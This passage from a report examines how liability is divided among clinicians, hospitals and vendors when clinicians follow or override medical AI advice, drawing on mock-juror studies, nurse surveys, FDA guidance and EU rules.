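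Overriding can also take more effort than agreeing. In the same survey, 57% of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% said they spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Those explanations are harder to give when nurses can't point to the step they disagree with. Strong and colleagues describe a related concern that opaque AI makes advice harder to contest and bad outcomes harder to investigate.

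Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal, organisational and structural support for responding to uncertainty or errors, although they largely left trust and accountability to their institutions. The sample was small, and the original interviews were about what information people needed rather than what they did after a mistake.

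Clinicians wanted to learn from that information how to act on an output within their normal work, while the AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures. A nurse who thinks a score looks wrong at night needs to know whom to call, and can't learn that from a detection rate. A phone number beside the score would help, as long as the person who answers has the authority to restrict the model or switch it off.

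## Who is answerable when a clinician follows or overrides a model?

A clinician may have to defend her decision whether she followed the model or overrode it. The hospital that installed the model and the vendor that built it may also be answerable for the outcome, but a patient who blames the software usually has to prove something about how it failed.

Courts have decided too few of these cases to show how they will divide the blame, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors and from the text of the rules. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

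### Four ways a decision can turn out

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who claims negligence must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). A breach means falling short of what a reasonably careful clinician would have done. A product claim against the vendor usually depends on whether the software was defective.

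| The clinician… | Clinician may answer for | Hospital may answer for | Vendor may answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| followed right advice | Carrying it out badly | Rarely anything | Rarely anything |
| followed wrong advice | Missing signs that it was wrong | Poor local testing, or ignoring a known fault | A defect or an inadequate warning |
| overrode right advice | Disregarding a warning she had seen | Letting false alarms pile up until staff dismissed them | A misleading display |
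| overrode wrong advice | Breaking hospital policy | Failing to act on the near miss | Failing to fix a reported fault |

Patients sometimes come to harm after a doctor follows correct advice, so a doctor who rightly sends home many patients with low HEART scores will eventually face an angry family. She can show a court the five items in the HEART score and the published risk. With an opaque model, she can show the model's score and any published test results, but she needs her own examination notes to show that the score made sense for this patient.

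A doctor who follows a model's wrong advice and sends a patient home would have trouble defending that decision if the patient had told her about a heart attack missing from the record. If the patient had instead told a triage nurse, who typed it into a field the model didn't read, the doctor would have a better defence. The patient might then blame the hospital for connecting the model badly or the vendor for specifying the wrong inputs.

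Opacity matters most here. With the Michigan tree, anyone can see that a "yes" to the question about earlier heart attacks would have sent her to coronary care. With an opaque model, her expert would have to rerun the software with that entry filled in, using the version that was running that night, which the vendor may have since replaced. According to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, opacity makes it harder to determine what caused an error, and therefore whether to blame the doctor who relied on the system or the developers who tested it.

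If a doctor sends a patient home against a model's correct recommendation to admit, the patient can use the hospital's log as evidence of what the doctor saw and when, without knowing how the model works. The model's opacity hurts the doctor in this case, because she can't point to a step in its reasoning that she had grounds to reject. She can still argue that the model was often wrong. Dismissing an alert isn't obviously careless when most of the model's alerts are false, as they were in Michigan with Epic's first sepsis model.

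When a doctor overrides a model's wrong advice, the patient is usually unharmed, so there is no negligence claim. But until somebody establishes the diagnosis, the hospital's records show only that the doctor departed from a recommendation.

Sánchez endorses a proposal that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected a system's advice, giving a reason other than the system's output. That would help in all four cases, although busy clinics may not have time for it.

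Many clinicians expect to be blamed whether they follow a model or override it. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, tested several kinds of decision support in simulated consultations with British doctors. The doctors and the actors playing patients all agreed that the clinician would be liable. Their agreement could affect what doctors do, though it doesn't show what a court would decide. Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing the blame for choices that developers and others made earlier. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, doctors worried about their legal position when they disagreed with the AI's assessment. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

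### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how lay people judge physicians who follow wrong advice or override right advice, the two decisions most likely to end in court. The study surveyed American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses, after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

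Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An approved AI system in routine use at the hospital recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability.

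Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American lay people, 1,358 German lay people and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, rather than on juries.

| Average rating | US lay people, 2020 | US lay people, repeat | German lay people | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
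| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' third rating as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

In 2020, a doctor who rejected an AI's recommendation of the standard dose was rated 1.9 points lower than one who accepted it. That gap combines two effects, because the doctor who rejected the recommendation also gave the nonstandard dose. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these effects. The AI's agreement raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whether or not the AI had recommended it.

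These ratings give doctors little reason to reject unusual AI advice. Legal scholars had worried that they would, because standard care was legally safer. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, a doctor who gave the standard one was rated slightly lower than one who followed the advice in 2020, and about the same in the American repeat. The results could therefore strongly encourage doctors to follow ordinary advice and remove one reason for resisting unusual advice.

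Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication, which is fair for the overall pattern, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points for either dose, about a third of what it added in 2020. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from how the two surveys recruited and excluded people. The German physicians rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice about the same whichever dose it recommended, which suggests that expert witnesses might not discourage doctors from following a model either.

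All of these results come from ratings of a single story. A real jury would hear experts argue about whether five times the usual dose was ever sensible, and would deliberate before reaching a verdict. The experiments also didn't vary whether the doctor could see the AI's reasons, so they can't show whether jurors would forgive her more readily for overriding an opaque model than a transparent one.

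### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 lay people judged hypothetical lawsuits. The radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

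| Brain-bleed case | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its negative results were wrong | One-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Participants judged her considerably more harshly when she had overridden a correct AI finding and, if anything, slightly more leniently when the AI had made the same mistake. A radiologist who doubts a flagged scan therefore has a legal reason to go along with the AI. If she follows a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary follow-up scan, but if she wrongly dismisses a real bleed, she is more likely to lose in court than if she had read the scan without AI.

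The size of that push depends on how much she thinks about lawsuits. Suppose she would order a follow-up scan whenever the chance of a bleed was above 9%, the threshold from the earlier admission example. If she considered only her own legal risk, a one-third higher chance of losing would lower her threshold to about 7%. The change is modest for one patient, but a department that reads thousands of scans would order noticeably more follow-ups.

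Telling people about the AI's errors made them less likely to blame the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect." This is plausible, and it gives hospitals another reason to measure a model's accuracy on their own patients. The same figures could help a doctor both decide whether to override the model and defend her decision afterwards.

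The order of work also affects how jurors judge the radiologist. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up study from March 2026 in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards.

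The patient in the story suffered the same harm either way. The second reading may have protected the radiologist by making the override look considered. But a second reading takes time, and a hospital that adopted double reading for legal reasons would need to check whether it also helped patients. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that such pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

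### Permission to override

A hospital sets rules in advance for what its staff may do, and it can discipline a nurse for breaking them even when her decision helped the patient. When a court decides who must pay for an injury, those rules don't settle what the law considers reasonable, although lawyers may use them as evidence.

Suppose a hospital lets nurses follow a sepsis model but requires a doctor's approval to override it. The model recommends a large amount of intravenous fluid for a patient with heart failure, and the nurse thinks the fluid could harm him. If a doctor tells her to go ahead, he shares responsibility for the result. If she can't reach one, she has to choose between breaking the rule and giving a treatment she considers dangerous. The hospital would then have to explain why it made her responsible for noticing a problem without giving her the authority to act on it.

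Requiring a doctor's approval can prevent needless overrides. Suppose a nurse wants to override 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of 900 right ones, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that the doctor approves 90% of her justified overrides and half of her unjustified ones. The last row assumes that, because calling him is a nuisance, she asks about only half of the overrides she wants and follows the model on the rest.

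| Final errors per 1,000 recommendations | Model wrong 100 times | Model wrong 400 times |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides alone | 130 | 220 |
| Doctor must approve, and she always asks | 91 | 214 |
| Doctor must approve, and she asks half the time | 96 | 307 |

The rule reduces errors with the more accurate model even if she often stays silent, but with the less accurate one, her silence does more harm than the doctor's second opinion prevents. These numbers exclude the time spent waiting for the doctor, which could matter a great deal in sepsis. They are also based on her raising good and bad doubts equally often, but a nurse who feels unsafe overriding AI, as many in the Black Book survey did, might call only when she is certain.

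A fairer policy would let the nurse pause a treatment she thinks is dangerous while she waits for the doctor. She wouldn't have to prove that the model was wrong, which she usually can't do with an opaque one. For urgent treatments, the hospital would also have to say how long she may wait and whom to call if the first doctor doesn't answer.

### Independent review in American law

In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device partly because clinicians can review its advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 sets four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as an ECG tracing. It must work with medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and be intended to let her "independently review the basis" for them, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

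The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. The guidance isn't legally binding. For independent review, it recommends a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing. It also recommends that the software warn the clinician about missing or unexpected inputs. Such a warning could have shown the woman's doctor that the entry for earlier heart attacks was blank.

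The recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. They don't require a clinician to be able to follow the calculation for an individual patient. So an opaque model could still meet this condition, as long as the clinician could learn what went into it, how developers built it and how well it performed.

The FDA doesn't exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its advice. For example, software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours remains a regulated device, and a sepsis alert would presumably be one too. Software that predicts future cardiovascular risk from facts such as smoking and blood pressure can avoid enforcement. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA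 still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

Oddly, an app that calculated a short, transparent score for emergency patients might fail the condition because the decision is urgent, even if the doctor could check the arithmetic in seconds. The question wouldn't arise for a printed card with the same score, because the card isn't software.

The exemption determines whether the FDA regulates the software as a device, not who is liable when a patient is harmed. But a vendor could cite it in court to argue that doctors were meant to review the product's output independently, so the doctor should have caught the error. The doctor could answer that a two-minute consultation gave her no realistic chance to catch it.

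A separate federal rule covers predictive tools that developers supply with certified health-record software. JD Supra's *Understanding ONC’s Health AI Transparency and Risk Management Regulatory Framework* reports that the rule took effect in March 2024 and that developers had to comply from 31 December that year. They must provide a "model card" with detailed information about each tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described this requirement as still current in January 2026.

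*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), a proposed rule from the federal health-technology office (ASTP/ONC), would remove the model-card requirements. It was published on 29 December 2025 and was open for comment until 27 February 2026. ASTP/ONC presents the removal as part of a wider effort to reduce costs for developers and healthcare providers. The requirements remain in force unless a final rule removes them. Without them, a hospital could still demand the same information in its contract, but a small rural hospital would have less bargaining power than a large one.

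### Oversight and explanation in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both vendors and hospitals when a system counts as high-risk, a category that includes most diagnostic software needing outside approval as a medical device. Under Article 14, vendors must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who needs a doctor's permission to override the system would probably not have enough authority, so the hospital might have to name the doctor as the overseer and make sure the doctor is available.

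Article 86 lets a patient ask the hospital to explain what role the AI played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must significantly affect her, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital doesn't have to explain how the model calculated its score. The right applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. It could cover a system like Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts, but usually not a sepsis model on a ward, which would be high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III.

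The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the Annex III classification, so it presumably has little practical effect before December 2027.

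The Act also doesn't determine who compensates a patient. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that the Act doesn't settle how clinicians, hospitals and developers should share responsibility for a decision they all influenced.

The new Product Liability Directive answers part of that question. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026; the previous rules still cover older ones. A patient normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

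Disclosure may not be enough when the evidence is a model that nobody can read. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove that the model was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the patient has to show only that the disputed point is likely. The court must then presume it, and the vendor can try to prove otherwise. The directive's introduction gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity.

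Suppose an EU hospital that bought its model in 2027 sent home the woman with the unrecorded heart attack. Her expert shows that the model gave unusually low risks to other patients with blank entries, but can't establish how it calculated hers. Under ordinary rules of proof, that gap could defeat her claim. Under the directive, a court could presume that the model was defective, and the vendor would have to show that it had handled the blank entry safely. This provision would give less help to a patient harmed by a readable rule, because her expert could read the rule.

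The vendor also can't reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the doctor should have noticed the error, although national law may let it recover part of the money from the hospital. This gives clinicians some protection from becoming liability sinks when they follow wrong advice from a defective model. A doctor who overrode correct advice doesn't get this protection, because the product worked and the patient's claim would be against the doctor or the hospital.
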